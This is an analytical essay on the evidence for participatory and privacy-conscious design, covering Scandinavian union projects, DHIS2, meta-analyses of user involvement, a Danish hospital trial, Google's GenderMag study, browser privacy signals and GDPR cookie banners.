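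The nurses' request is good evidence that they found the system useful, since they had nothing to gain by flattering the researchers after the project ended. It is weak evidence that patients benefited, because nobody measured whether care on the ward improved. Danish researchers later tried to measure such improvements in trials of hospital records. Whether the nurses kept their system depended on a maintenance contract they didn't control.

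Participation was harder to keep going than software because it took staff time every week. Clement's own project, at a Canadian university, involved 25 secretaries and had money to hire temporary staff to cover for them during meetings. The nurses in the Florence project still had their ordinary duties. Friis found that the computers her participants had used to try out designs were removed when the project ended. The researchers also found it hard to hand over control while they were still there. One user told Friis that she was the expert, "so who are we to dispute your decisions".

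There were exceptions. In Norway, where some projects had made long-term survival a main goal, local participatory design work continued after the researchers left, though not always in ways the researchers had expected. At the Canadian university, a strike led to a training programme modelled on Clement's project, but the programme still relied on one of the people who had started it. Some UTOPIA researchers later worked with a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate and trained it to continue without them. By their own assessment, their methods still had a strong influence there.

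### UTOPIA's software and its methods

The early projects had taught union members to bargain over new systems, but unions could bargain only over products that were for sale. In 1981, the Nordic graphic workers' union and Swedish and Danish researchers started UTOPIA to create a better product. They wanted software for newspaper layout and image processing that would use printers' skills instead of replacing them. Five union members took part. The print workers' mock-ups date from this project.

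The group delivered a specification to Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher that was spending about $10 million on a newspaper system called TIPS. The first pilot was at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. Accounts of what happened there differ. Kraft and Bansler write that the paper bought the technology. In *Co-operative Design*, a talk that UTOPIA veterans gave in 2000, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues say that the paper used the image system in real production. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, newspapers tested the application but never used it, because Liber ran short of capital. These accounts are compatible if *Aftonbladet* used a pilot of the image system and Liber never finished the complete product.

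Susanne Bødker, one of the researchers, gave Clement two reasons for the failure. The Scandinavian market for such software was 3 per cent the size of the American one, and Liber lacked the technical competence to develop and sell the product. Neither reason has much to do with how well the printers had designed it. Liber also had little time. Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984, when the project was ending, and cheaper desktop publishing soon followed, so even a well-run company might have lost the market.

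The printers also wanted the work around the machines to be organised more democratically, and the pilot failed more clearly at this. The UTOPIA group was supposed to help *Aftonbladet* reorganise the work and to recommend training, but management refused to cooperate and the journalists' union was also opposed. The newspaper adopted the technology without the reorganisation. It could do this because the workers had designed the tool but had no power over how management used it.

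Bjerknes and Bratteteig also doubt that the plan was fair to everyone who worked at the newspapers. Newspapers employed typists, most of them women, to key in text that journalists had written on typewriters. One UTOPIA report suggested that these typists could take over some of the graphic workers' tasks as the technology changed, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of this in the work agreements the project approved. The union had paid attention to the skilled printers, whom it represented.

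UTOPIA's methods did much better than its software. Bødker and her colleagues write that most developers now "pay at least lip service" to the standard of involving users early, with rough models they can try out. Kyng reports that by 1994 Lotus and IBM were testing paper mock-ups of their interfaces before they settled what a product would do. He adds that the Nordic employers' association thought UTOPIA such a success for the unions that it decided to run a similar project.

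UTOPIA's contribution to this spread is uncertain. Researchers in the United States and Britain were developing their own ways of involving users at the same time, and any company that had lost money on confusing software had a reason to consult users earlier. UTOPIA probably affected how they involved users, since designers worldwide cite its mock-ups. The methods also spread without their original purpose. Lotus could use a paper screen to learn what customers liked without giving anyone a say over working conditions.

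### Did Scandinavian workplaces change?

In 1992, Philip Kraft, an American sociologist, and Jørgen Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, started a long argument by concluding that the projects had made no major difference to daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They thought the obstacle was the Scandinavian system of industrial relations, not the design methods. American admirers had seen that system as the projects' great advantage.

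Under the main Danish agreement, an employer had to tell employees about planned changes and listen to their response. The employer could then introduce any technology that the law and existing contracts allowed, and workers could not strike while a contract was in force. The separate technology agreement that Danish unions had won became part of this main agreement. A steward who had taken the week-long course might therefore propose an excellent alternative to management's plan but have no way to make management adopt it.

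National unions were reluctant to change this. They had built their influence over decades of cooperation with employers, and a local union that drew up rival plans put that relationship at risk. Kraft and Bansler also relied on studies by Danish researchers. Four case studies from 1986 had found that local unions mostly tried to stop or slow new technology because they feared for jobs. Another review found that employees usually became involved after management had made the important decisions.

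This evidence is better than opinion, but it is narrow. Apart from the *Aftonbladet* story, nearly all of it is Danish, and it may not apply to Norway, where the law gave employees a right to take part in designing systems. It also contains no comparison, so the courses may have increased Danish stewards' influence even if that influence remained small.

Kyng replied with *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994), and his critics, Bansler and Kraft, answered in the same journal with *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994). They addressed his main complaints that they had misrepresented the researchers, ignored how the approach had developed, and presented known limits as discoveries. Kyng had quoted an admission, from a 1987 text he co-wrote, that a local union "cannot really compete with management". Bansler and Kraft pointed out that the passage began by calling the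 strategy "workable and most useful".

They also corrected their earlier statement that unions paid for the early projects. Most of the money had come from governments. As an example, they quoted Kyng's own account of an early Danish grant. The research council did not want to fund a project with the unions, and agreed only after people from the union federation told it unofficially that the council's membership would otherwise change. The story also weakens their claim that national union leaders had no interest in the work, at least at the beginning.

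The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Bansler and Kraft wrote that no one disputes the researchers' influence on Scandinavian unions and academic research. The results Kyng listed were mainly courses, agreements, new ideas within the unions and models for later projects, which are influences of that kind. He also conceded that neither the unions nor the researchers had continued with UTOPIA's model of designing new products for workers, because the conditions it needed never arose.

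The critics' strongest evidence on whether daily work changed comes from the other side of the debate. In 2000, Bødker and her colleagues wrote that the projects of the early 1980s had contributed to laws and agreements, but that work had not really become more rewarding. In their view, work improved later, when top managers at companies such as the engineering group ABB decided that they needed more skilled and involved staff. By then the unions were weaker. If this account is right, jobs improved roughly as the unions had proposed, but because employers had come to want the change.

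### The TCO label

Bødker and Kyng say the unions failed to offer real alternatives to commercial products, with one important exception. TCO, the Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, created a certificate for computer screens that met its health and environmental requirements. By 2000, Bødker and her colleagues reported, more than 100 million people worldwide had screens or computers labeled TCO'95 or TCO'99. By comparison, the union that UTOPIA designed for had about 50,000 members.

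The label worked through purchasing. TCO published its requirements, manufacturers submitted their products for certification, and buyers could look for the mark. An employer ordering a thousand screens could require the label in the contract without knowing anything about electromagnetic fields. Manufacturers sell the same models in many countries, so a requirement that mattered to Swedish buyers could change what people bought in Canada. Bødker and her colleagues say that support from user organisations was important in turning the label into a market advantage, and they name a union official, Per-Erik Boivie, as the driving force.

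A Swedish union took up office workers' complaints about screens and turned them into requirements that a laboratory could test. The workers did not design monitors with engineers, so participation in the UTOPIA sense played a small part in the label. Most people with a certified screen did not know that a union was involved. The label is therefore better evidence of what organised buyers can achieve than of what design workshops can, although without the union there might have been no one to organise the buyers.

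The figure of 100 million also overstates the effect, because it includes screens that would have met the requirements anyway. A Swedish government board had issued guidelines on screen emissions by 1990, and some manufacturers were already following them. TCO's limits were stricter, so the label probably reduced emissions further, but estimating its effect fairly would require measuring comparable models sold with and without it. Flat screens later eliminated most of the emissions that had worried people about older tube screens.

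The label is still used under the name TCO Certified. It now covers laptops, phones and other equipment as well as displays, and it also sets requirements for working conditions in the factories. The Swedish unions tried to do something similar for workplace software, which is harder to test in a laboratory, by setting up a prize for which users nominated systems that served them well. The first winner was a scheduling program at a hospital in Falun, where nurses in the emergency department said it gave them "much more freedom" in choosing their hours.

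### DHIS2

DHIS2 is free software that health ministries use to collect and analyse figures from clinics, such as the number of children vaccinated in each district. It grew out of the Health Information Systems Program, which researchers from Norway and South Africa began in Cape Town in the mid-1990s. The end of apartheid had left South Africa with separate health services to merge, each with its own forms. The researchers brought the Scandinavian tradition to the programme and developed early versions of the software with local health staff, who tried them and asked for changes. Bødker and Kyng present the programme as one of the projects that give them hope for participatory design.

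Ministries in more than 70 low- and middle-income countries now use DHIS2, many of them as their national system. No other software with roots in Scandinavian participatory design is used nearly as widely. Participation can partly explain DHIS2's design. People who had worked with clinics in different districts had good reason to build a system that let each health service define its own forms and indicators without a programmer. That flexibility later made the system easier for other countries to adopt.

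Public money explains more of DHIS2's scale. The South African government adopted the early software nationally. Norway's aid agency and international funders, including the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, have since supported its development and introduction in other countries. Ministries with small budgets needed a way to produce the figures that donors asked for, and they could use the software without paying a licence fee. Without DHIS2, the same ministries and donors would have wanted another reporting system and would probably have paid for one.

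It is harder to say how much influence the people who enter the data have today. When a ministry adopts DHIS2, its officials and their advisers can choose what to collect, and a nurse may simply receive a longer form. We can't tell from the number of countries using the software whether she had a say in it. A better test would be to count how many of the changes made to the software in a given year began with requests from clinics, from ministries and from donors.

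DHIS2 avoided the two problems that had ended the earlier projects. Its funders kept paying after the pilot stage, the point at which Liber had run out of capital. The researchers also stayed, and the University of Oslo still coordinates the software's development some three decades after the work in Cape Town began.

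## Does involving users measurably improve the finished system?

Software projects that involve their users turn out somewhat better, on average, than projects that don't. The difference is larger in how people feel about a system than in how much it improves their work. Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, found this by comparing hundreds of projects, but they can rarely tell from these comparisons whether participation caused the better results. A trial in a Danish hospital and a study of an internal tool at Google come closer to showing cause, because the researchers observed what people did with a particular system.

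### What reviewers found when they counted studies

In *User Involvement and MIS Success* (1984), Ives and Olson reviewed 22 studies and found that only 36 per cent showed a positive effect from involving users. They concluded that researchers had not convincingly demonstrated the benefits, and they blamed weak theory and flawed methods. Cavaye reviewed 19 later studies in 1995 and found a positive effect in 37 per cent.

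Bano and Zowghi (2014), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, reviewed 87 studies from 1980 to 2012 and got a more favourable result, though their totals conflict. The abstract, both in the manuscript and as published in 2015, gives 52 positive studies, 12 negative and 23 uncertain. The body of the manuscript gives 59, 7 and 21, as does their earlier conference paper, *User involvement in software development and system success*. The positive share is 60 per cent by the first count and 68 per cent by the second.

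The results seem to depend on the research method. By the manuscript's figures, about two-thirds of the surveys were positive, but only 40 per cent of the case studies were. Survey researchers ask many people a few questions, often once the system is running, while case study researchers may stay long enough to see the arguments and delays. Researchers may also prefer to write case studies about projects in trouble.

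Counting studies this way gives a survey of 30 people the same weight as a survey of 3,000. It also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, which an organisation would want to know before taking nurses off a ward for five days of workshops.

### How large is the difference?

*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008), a meta-analysis that combines the numerical results of 82 studies to estimate the size of participation's effects, describes participation as "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation had stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction, intention to use a system and actual use, than on productivity outcomes, such as team performance and the quality of the project. Compared with the results of research on participation in management generally, the effects on attitudes were similar, but the effects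 on productivity were smaller in software projects.

An earlier meta-analysis by Hwang and Thorn, *The effect of user engagement on system success* (1999), fits this only partly. Across 25 studies, participation correlated moderately with system quality, system use, user satisfaction and impact on the organisation, but only minimally with impact on individual users.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things are unrelated. By a common convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is moderate. Suppose the correlation between user participation and success is 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. Of 100 projects with more participation than usual, about 60 would be more successful than the typical project, compared with about 40 of 100 with less participation than usual. At a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be 53 and 47. A manager with a dozen projects might notice the difference at 0.3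 after a few years but would probably never notice it at 0.1.

Results also vary widely around that average. In *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, Abelein and Paech (2013) found 50 studies that related how a team developed a system, including how much users took part, to the system's success. The relationship was positive in 47 of them, but the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.69. On the same assumptions as before, between 34 and 74 of every 100 high-participation projects would do better than the typical project, depending on the study.

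Some of the negative results make sense because workshops take time and users who see a prototype ask for changes. In one study that Abelein and Paech collected, Heinbokel and colleagues found that user participation was associated with worse results on measures that Abelein and Paech group under keeping to time and budget. A project can finish late because of participation and still produce a better system, so whether it counts as a success depends on what the researcher measured.

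The effect probably also depends on the kind of product. *The effectiveness of customer participation in new product development*, a meta-analysis covering all kinds of products, found larger benefits for small firms, low-tech industries and products sold to other businesses. A large technology company that sells to the public is the opposite in all three respects. However, the benefits were also larger where technology was changing quickly, which would favour such a company.

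Schermann and Merz (2018), in *User participation in information systems projects*, assembled the largest sample, 226 studies of 42,330 projects. They concluded that participation is necessary for better outcomes but not sufficient. It is easy to accept that participation isn't sufficient, but "necessary" is a strong word for a result based on correlations, since an average across thousands of projects doesn't rule out that some did well without consulting users.

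### Satisfied users may have had no influence

User satisfaction is the most common measure of success in this literature. Bano and Zowghi explain that researchers adopted it largely because the financial return on a system is hard to calculate. Of the 87 studies they reviewed, 23 reported satisfaction as a benefit of involving users, and seven reported workplace democracy.

The people who started participatory design (PD) would have considered this a poor exchange. Ives and Olson described what they called symbolic involvement, in which a project asks for users' input and then ignores it. Users who enjoyed the meetings and never learned what happened to their suggestions could still report being satisfied. A high satisfaction score would then show that the consultation had been pleasant, even if no one had changed the software.

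If a project mainly needs people to accept a system, He and King recommend designing participation so that users feel psychologically involved. If it needs productivity, they recommend using participation to teach developers about the work. This is sensible advice for managers, but they could follow the first part without letting users influence the design. One study in Bano and Zowghi's review listed manipulation among the problems of user involvement, meaning that developers may talk users into accepting a system that does not meet their needs.

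The word "user" also has a broader meaning in these studies than it had in Scandinavia. PD projects generally used it for the workers who operate a system, excluding their managers. Joint Application Development, an American method that also appears in these studies, counts managers as users. A positive result may therefore come from a project that involved the head of accounts but none of the clerks. Bano and Zowghi quote one study that found no gain in satisfaction from greater involvement of lower-level users or of users of routine transaction systems. These users resemble the workers the Scandinavian unions wanted to help, although satisfaction was not the unions' main goal.

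### Do successful projects simply invite more participation?

Most of these studies measured participation and success at about the same time, often by asking the same people about both. A user who likes a new system may remember the planning meetings as more useful than they were. Three studies in Abelein and Paech's review tested whether success affects people's attitudes and sense of involvement, rather than the reverse, and all three found positive correlations, from 0.24 to 0.93. These results suggest that people's accounts of their own involvement depend partly on how the system turned out, though they do not show that success increases actual participation.

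Good management could also produce both user participation and a successful system. An organisation with money, time and committed senior staff can release people for workshops and hire better programmers. Abelein and Paech report correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 between such organisational factors and the way a system is developed, and of 0.04 to 0.57 between the same factors and success. Using the highest figure from each range, good management would create a correlation of about 0.2 (0.36 × 0.57) between participation and success even if participation had no effect. That is a large part of a moderate correlation. Using the lowest figures, it would create almost none.

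Simple correlations can understate as well as overstate the benefit of involving users. For example, a hospital may call in nurses because its new records system is failing, so heavy participation coincides with bad results even if the nurses helped. More surveys of the same kind will not resolve this, because they cannot show how the same project would have turned out without its users.

### A hospital ward that set its goals in advance

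PD researchers could have supplied better evidence, since they are present while users and designers work together, but they have mostly written about the workshops. In *Unfolding participation over time*, Saad-Sulonen, Eriksson and colleagues (2018) observe that reports in the field are often limited to a single activity and rarely cover what happens between activities, although interest in what happens after a project ends has grown. That fits the shortage of evaluations that Bossen, Dindler and Iversen found, and the retrospective by Clement and his colleagues, which relies on researchers' own accounts.

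Jesper Simonsen and Morten Hertzum have tried to do better by asking clinicians to state the effects they want from a system before anyone builds it, then checking for those effects in real use. *Sustained Participatory Design* (Simonsen and Hertzum, 2012) describes a 2005 trial at the stroke unit of Roskilde Hospital in Denmark. The unit had nine beds and treated about 850 patients a year. Like most Danish wards at the time, it kept most of its clinical records on paper.

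Between August and October, doctors and nurses spent five full days designing an electronic patient record with staff from CSC Scandihealth, the company that was developing it. They drew screens on flip charts, discussed a PowerPoint version at the next workshop, and later tried a running prototype. They also specified what the system should achieve. The chief physician wanted to complete the daily ward round alone. Until then a nurse had escorted him, which took time away from patients. The staff also wanted a better overview of all the patients at the morning conference and during nursing shift handovers.

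CSC then built the system and loaded five years of patient data into it. For five days in December, the unit used it around the clock instead of paper. Other wards still used paper, so back-office staff sent them the unit's requests and typed in the replies, day and night. People who knew the system well were also on the ward at all hours, in case a misunderstanding put a patient at risk.

The chief physician could do his rounds without a nurse, and Simonsen and Hertzum report that a quantitative analysis confirmed other benefits. Setting the goals beforehand makes these results more believable, because an evaluator with no stated goals can measure twenty things and report only the three that improved. Here, the ward round would have visibly failed if the physician had still needed a nurse.

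The trial compared a new electronic record with paper, not with an electronic record that CSC had designed without the staff. A standard product might also have let the doctor work alone, since he would no longer have needed someone to find and carry the papers. The trial lasted only five days and had experts standing by all night, which few wards have. About a dozen new patients would have arrived, far too few to reveal any difference in recovery. The vendor also badly wanted a successful trial to show future customers, and the two researchers who evaluated the experiment had helped to run it.

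The staff's influence is clearest in changes that nobody had planned. At handovers, the nurse in charge used to hold the record and read out the important parts. Once the record was projected on a wall, all the nurses read it and discussed what it meant. Halfway through the trial, CSC added a panel of nursing observations to the morning conference screen at the nurses' request. The request, who made it and the resulting change are all documented within a single week, so this change is much easier to credit to participation than the doctor's solitary rounds. After the trial, the nurses asked for more structure in their notes, surprising the regional officials, who had expected them to resist it.

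### Health apps designed with patients

Patients often help to design digital health tools, and medical researchers are used to running randomised trials. But trials of co-designed tools usually compare an app with ordinary care, so they test the app as a whole, not the effect of involving patients in its design.

A fair test would compare two apps for the same condition, one designed with patients and the other without them, by equally good teams with the same budget. Such a trial would be expensive because the difference between two decent apps is likely to be small. If having an app improves an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If designing with patients adds another 0.1, a trial comparing the two apps needs about 1,570 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.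 The developers would also have to pay for an app they expect to be worse.

In pooled trials, health research that patients or communities helped to run led to small to moderate improvements in outcomes such as people's confidence in managing their health and their access to services. There is little evidence on whether these gains last. The results also support co-designed tools only indirectly, because helping to plan a study is different from helping to design an app. Engagement would be easier to test than health, since an app can record how often people open it, but a patient who opens an app every day may be responding to its reminders rather than benefiting from it.

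### Google's redesign of a code review tool

The best measurement of a change in a working product comes from GenderMag, a method in which no users need to take part. Developed at Oregon State University, it helps software teams find features that work less well for women. Team members step through a task while imagining themselves as one of two invented users. "Abi" prefers step-by-step instructions, avoids risk and has less confidence with computers, while "Tim" likes to learn by exploring. Their traits come from research on average differences between women and men, and many people of either sex have some traits of both.

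Earlier evidence came mainly from small laboratory studies. In one, *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (2019), Vorvoreanu and colleagues asked 20 university staff and students to use a search engine before and after a GenderMag redesign. Women failed twice as often as men with the original version. Both did better with the new version, and the gap disappeared.

Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024), in *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*, studied the method at Google with data from tens of thousands of people. Before a Google programmer's change can enter the company's main code, a colleague generally has to review it in an internal tool called Critique. Its Suggest Edit feature lets reviewers write a correction directly into the code instead of describing it in a comment. In the old version, reviewers could comment from either of two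 views of a file but could use Suggest Edit in only one, by clicking a small pencil icon.

In 2019 a small group spent about three and a half hours walking through the feature as Abi and as Tim. They found 30 problems, and the team fixed ten before releasing the new version. It left the others because some were expensive to fix, some probably affected few people, and some fixes would have caused difficulties for other users. The Suggest Edit button now appeared in both views, had a text label, and was as prominent as the button for commenting on a file. The user guide listed the feature among the main tasks, and "Save" became "Save suggestion", because a cautious reviewer might fear that "Save" would permanently change the author's code.

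The researchers counted how many comments each new reviewer wrote before first sending a suggested edit. They compared two 34-month periods, one before the redesign and one after, and left out about ten months in between when both versions were in use. No reviewer appeared in both periods, so no one in the second group had learned the old version of the feature. The analysis also allowed for people who had not yet found the feature when a period ended, and adjusted for reviewers' jobs and seniority.

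In the old version, men found the feature sooner than women. In the new one, women and men were equally likely to find it, and at any given point both were 2.4 times as likely to find it as men had been in the old version. If 30 in 100 men would have found the old feature within a certain number of comments, about 58 in 100 people would find the new one in that time, which is fewer than 2.4 times as many.

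By the standards of this literature, the evidence is very good. The product was in daily use, the logs recorded behaviour instead of opinions, and the effect was still measurable almost three years after the release. The walkthrough had also predicted that women would find the feature later than men, and the logs showed that they did. The researchers were not independent, since they worked for Google and had helped with the redesign, but GenderMag's inventors contributed little to the study beyond a training session and comments on a draft.

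Part of the overall increase could have come from GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, which introduced a similar feature in October 2018. People who joined Google later may have arrived already looking for it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not measure this directly, so they used seniority as a rough substitute. The closing of the gap between women and men is harder to explain by GitHub's feature, because the feature would have had to help women much more than men, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

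That is good evidence that the redesign worked, but weaker evidence that GenderMag was responsible. The team was already rewriting Critique's interface, and a few users had reported trouble with Suggest Edit, so an ordinary usability review might have led to the same button. The hidden icon came up as a problem in both Abi's and Tim's walkthroughs, so designers who think like Tim might have noticed it without GenderMag. The clearer user guide and the "Save suggestion" label came only from Abi's walkthrough, but all three changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much those two helped close the gap.

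## When did privacy by design change products, and what did law add?

The team that redesigned Google's code review tool could release its changes as soon as they were ready, but privacy designers seldom can, because the companies whose products they want to change often make money from users' data. Two voluntary web standards reached millions of browsers but did little to change what websites collected. Laws changed more, especially where a rule named a particular setting and a regulator could check it. Where the law required companies to ask permission, many made it difficult to refuse. Contact-tracing apps were unusual because Apple and Google controlled the phones and could impose a privacy design even on governments.

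### Two standards that websites could ignore

*Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits in a year, once each, would take 244 hours. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) would have had the browser check policies instead. A website would post a file at a set location on its server, describing in a standard code what data it collected, why, and who received it. The browser would fetch the file, compare it with the user's preferences, and act on any mismatch. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published P3P in 2002 after five years of work.

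Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer and Netscape used it in one version of its browser, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. *P3P Deployment on Websites*, by Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, found P3P on 10 per cent of the sites in the top 20 results of typical searches, and on 21 per cent for shopping searches. Some of the companies running these sites wanted a reputation for privacy. Most of the others used P3P because Internet Explorer 6 might block their cookies if sent without a "compact policy", a short P3P summary.

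Internet Explorer checked these summaries only for codes on a list of unacceptable practices, so it could block cookies from a site that honestly disclosed intrusive practices and accept them from one that sent nonsense. Amazon's summary consisted of the made-up code "AMZN", and Facebook's was at one point "HONK". *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the summaries of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same faulty policy, which the researchers traced to a Microsoft support page and several blog posts. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*, 98 per cent of the invalid summaries left cookies unblocked under the browser's default settings.

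People who worked on P3P disagree about why it failed. Cranor blames the lack of incentives and enforcement. The US government's interest in online privacy had pushed the industry towards P3P in the 1990s, but that pressure had subsided by 2002, and as of June 2012 no American regulator had publicly acted against a false P3P policy. Rigo Wenning, the W3C's legal counsel, told Out-Law News that the main failure was by browser makers, who received all the P3P information but showed users almost none of it.

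Cranor describes a laboratory experiment that gives Wenning some support. She and her colleagues asked 89 people to buy two products with their own credit cards, using a search engine that could show a privacy rating beside each shop. The shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Most people bought from the cheapest shops when they saw no ratings, but a significant number paid extra for privacy when they did. Browsers that displayed such ratings might have changed what people did, but they would also have given shops a stronger reason to lie, which would have made enforcement more necessary.

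Do Not Track, first proposed in 2009, was much simpler. When a user switched on a setting, the browser added "DNT: 1" to every request, telling the website that the user preferred not to be tracked. By 2018 all the major browsers offered it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But the final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), set no rules for what a website had to do when it received the message. It defined only how a site could report whether it was complying.

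The specification also required browsers to leave the setting off until the user deliberately chose otherwise. Microsoft had turned it on by default in a version of Internet Explorer in 2012, and advertisers objected that a signal chosen by Microsoft did not express users' wishes. Few people would send the signal if it was off by default, but turning it on by default gave advertisers an excuse to ignore it. In January 2019 the W3C closed the working group, explaining that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

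Do Not Track shipped in every major browser and probably prevented very little tracking. It may have done some harm, since a person who turned on a setting with that name could reasonably believe the tracking had stopped.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

Like Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that adds a short message to each request. GPC's message asks the website not to sell or share the person's data. But according to *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024), businesses have had to comply with GPC in California since January 2021, in Colorado since July 2024 and in Connecticut since January 2025. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, says California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that a company breaks state law if it ignores the signal.

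Companies now have a reason to respond, though many still don't. In April 2026, CalMatters reported an audit by webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, which suggested "industrial-scale noncompliance with California requirements". Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance across many sites in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* and concluded that regulators should concentrate on big publishers. Compliance is rising slowly, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026).

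The penalties are modest so far. California's privacy agency and attorney general imposed a little over $4.22 million in the first quarter of 2026 for privacy violations of all kinds, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Browsers will have to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027, but Digital Policy Alert notes that browser developers will not be liable if a website ignores it.

Because the two signals are so alike, comparing them gives unusually good evidence of what law adds. The comparison is imperfect because GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, and it arrived when most large companies already employed privacy staff. A stricter test would send the signal to the same websites from visitors in California and in a state with no such law, then check whether the sites treated the two groups differently.

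### What Article 25 requires

The EU turned privacy by design into a general duty in Article 25 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the law's principles into practice, for example by collecting no more data than it needs. It must do this both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. Which measures are appropriate depends on the risks to people, the cost and the available technology.

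The article's second paragraph, on defaults, is more definite. Unless the user chooses otherwise, a product may process only the data necessary for each purpose, and it may not open someone's data to an unlimited number of people. The running app from the first section would almost certainly break this rule if it made every new user's maps public by default. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether the first paragraph also requires the app to warn runners that a map reveals their home.

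Article 25 places the duty on the organisation that uses the data rather than on the supplier of its software. A clinic that buys a badly designed records system is responsible for it, while the law affects the vendor mainly through customers who ask for something better. Small customers may have little influence over what a large vendor builds.

Regulators have used the rule on defaults in some large cases. In 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default in the second half of 2020. But TikTok had already made the accounts of users under 16 private in January 2021, months before the Irish investigation began. The fine can't have caused that change, but fear of a fine might have, as might bad publicity or the British code for children's services, which was about to take effect.

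Changes are easier to trace when the law is more specific. The EU's Digital Markets Act lists what the largest platforms must and must not do, while Article 25 of the GDPR has no such list. In *Designing Value-Based Platforms*, Stiehle, Funke and colleagues (2026) read about 650 pages of compliance reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta and identified 15 kinds of design measure, each corresponding to an obligation in the Act. These include letting people remove preinstalled apps or install others from outside the official store. The reports are the companies' own descriptions of their compliance, and some investigations are still open, but an outsider can at least check whether an iPhone in Paris accepts another app store.

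### Privacy officers and engineers

Legal scholars disagree about whether a vague duty helps. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies and found that they had real influence and took part in product decisions. The officers said their job had grown from checking written rules to predicting what customers would find acceptable. Bamberger and Mulligan credited this partly to the vagueness of American law. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair" practices without defining them in advance, so companies needed an expert who could guess which practices it would punish. New laws requiring companies to announce data breaches also made senior managers pay attention.

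Ari Waldman's conclusion was much less optimistic. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) he also interviewed engineers and product staff, and found that privacy officers' ideas seldom reached the people building the product. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes "symbolic compliance", in which a company produces policies, impact assessments and training records that make it look compliant while its products stay much the same. If regulators and courts then accept the paperwork as proof of compliance, the company has effectively decided for itself what the law means. Waldman sees vagueness in the law as the problem, and has criticised Article 25 for it.

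The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the industry regarded as leaders, so their interviews show what a strong privacy office can do but not how common such offices are. The officers also had an obvious reason to describe their work as important. Waldman's engineers may never have heard about a feature that the privacy office stopped before anyone asked them to build it. None of the researchers counted product changes. Checking how many of 100 randomly chosen privacy impact assessments led to a different design would tell us more than another round of interviews, but it would require access to a company's files.

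Studies of technical staff mostly support Waldman. Irit Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers for *Privacy by Designers* (2018) and found that many thought of privacy as data security. A developer with this view would encrypt a runner's home address without asking whether the company needed to store it.

The designers who decide what users see may have even less to do with privacy. For *PrivacyMotiv* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Wen and colleagues spoke to 16 professionals who design or research user interfaces, most of them at companies with more than 5,000 employees. Thirteen took part in design reviews at least every two weeks, but none of the 16 had ever carried out a privacy review. Eleven had run into privacy checks elsewhere in their work, typically in meetings with engineers or other departments, and several relied on a product manager or senior colleague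 to notice privacy problems. One team learned of a problem only when users complained to the marketing department.

The researchers recruited the sixteen participants through a personal network and an online design community, so the sample can't represent the profession. Lawyers at the participants' companies may also have reviewed the same products without their knowledge. The finding is still a problem for privacy by design, which depends on someone raising privacy while the screens are easy to change.

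Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their software uses a language model to write stories about vulnerable people using an app, such as a bullied teenager whose private listening session expires without warning, and marks the screens that caused the harm. Participants listed 46 problems in two fictional apps when they used the software, compared with 29 when they used their own methods. But the software had already pointed out design flaws to them, so part of the increase may just be participants repeating what they had read. It would take a trial inside a company to find out whether the designers would raise such problems at work, and whether anyone would delay a release to fix them.

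### How cookie banners defeat consent

Almost everyone who uses the web in Europe has seen the cookie banners that privacy law produced. They began to appear after a 2009 amendment to the EU's rules on electronic communications, and the GDPR made them more common. *Okay, whatever* (Habib and Li, 2022) cites a study of 6,579 websites that found a 16 per cent increase in banners when the GDPR took effect. There is little doubt that the law caused this, since few site owners would have put a box in front of their own front page without a legal reason.

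The value behind the banner is control over one's own data. European law turns this value into the norm that a website needs permission before it tracks someone. The person must give permission by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count, and must be able to withdraw it later. An engineer can build to these requirements in an afternoon. But the law leaves the design of the banner to the website's owner, who usually wants visitors to say yes.

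The result is often a banner with a large "Accept" button and no "Reject" button, so users have to follow a link to the settings to refuse. Many websites buy their banners from specialist suppliers, and *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that 38 per cent of these suppliers offered only designs with such nudges. Habib and Li cite an analysis of nearly 30,000 sites, which found that 21.3 per cent placed cookies even after the user had explicitly opted out.

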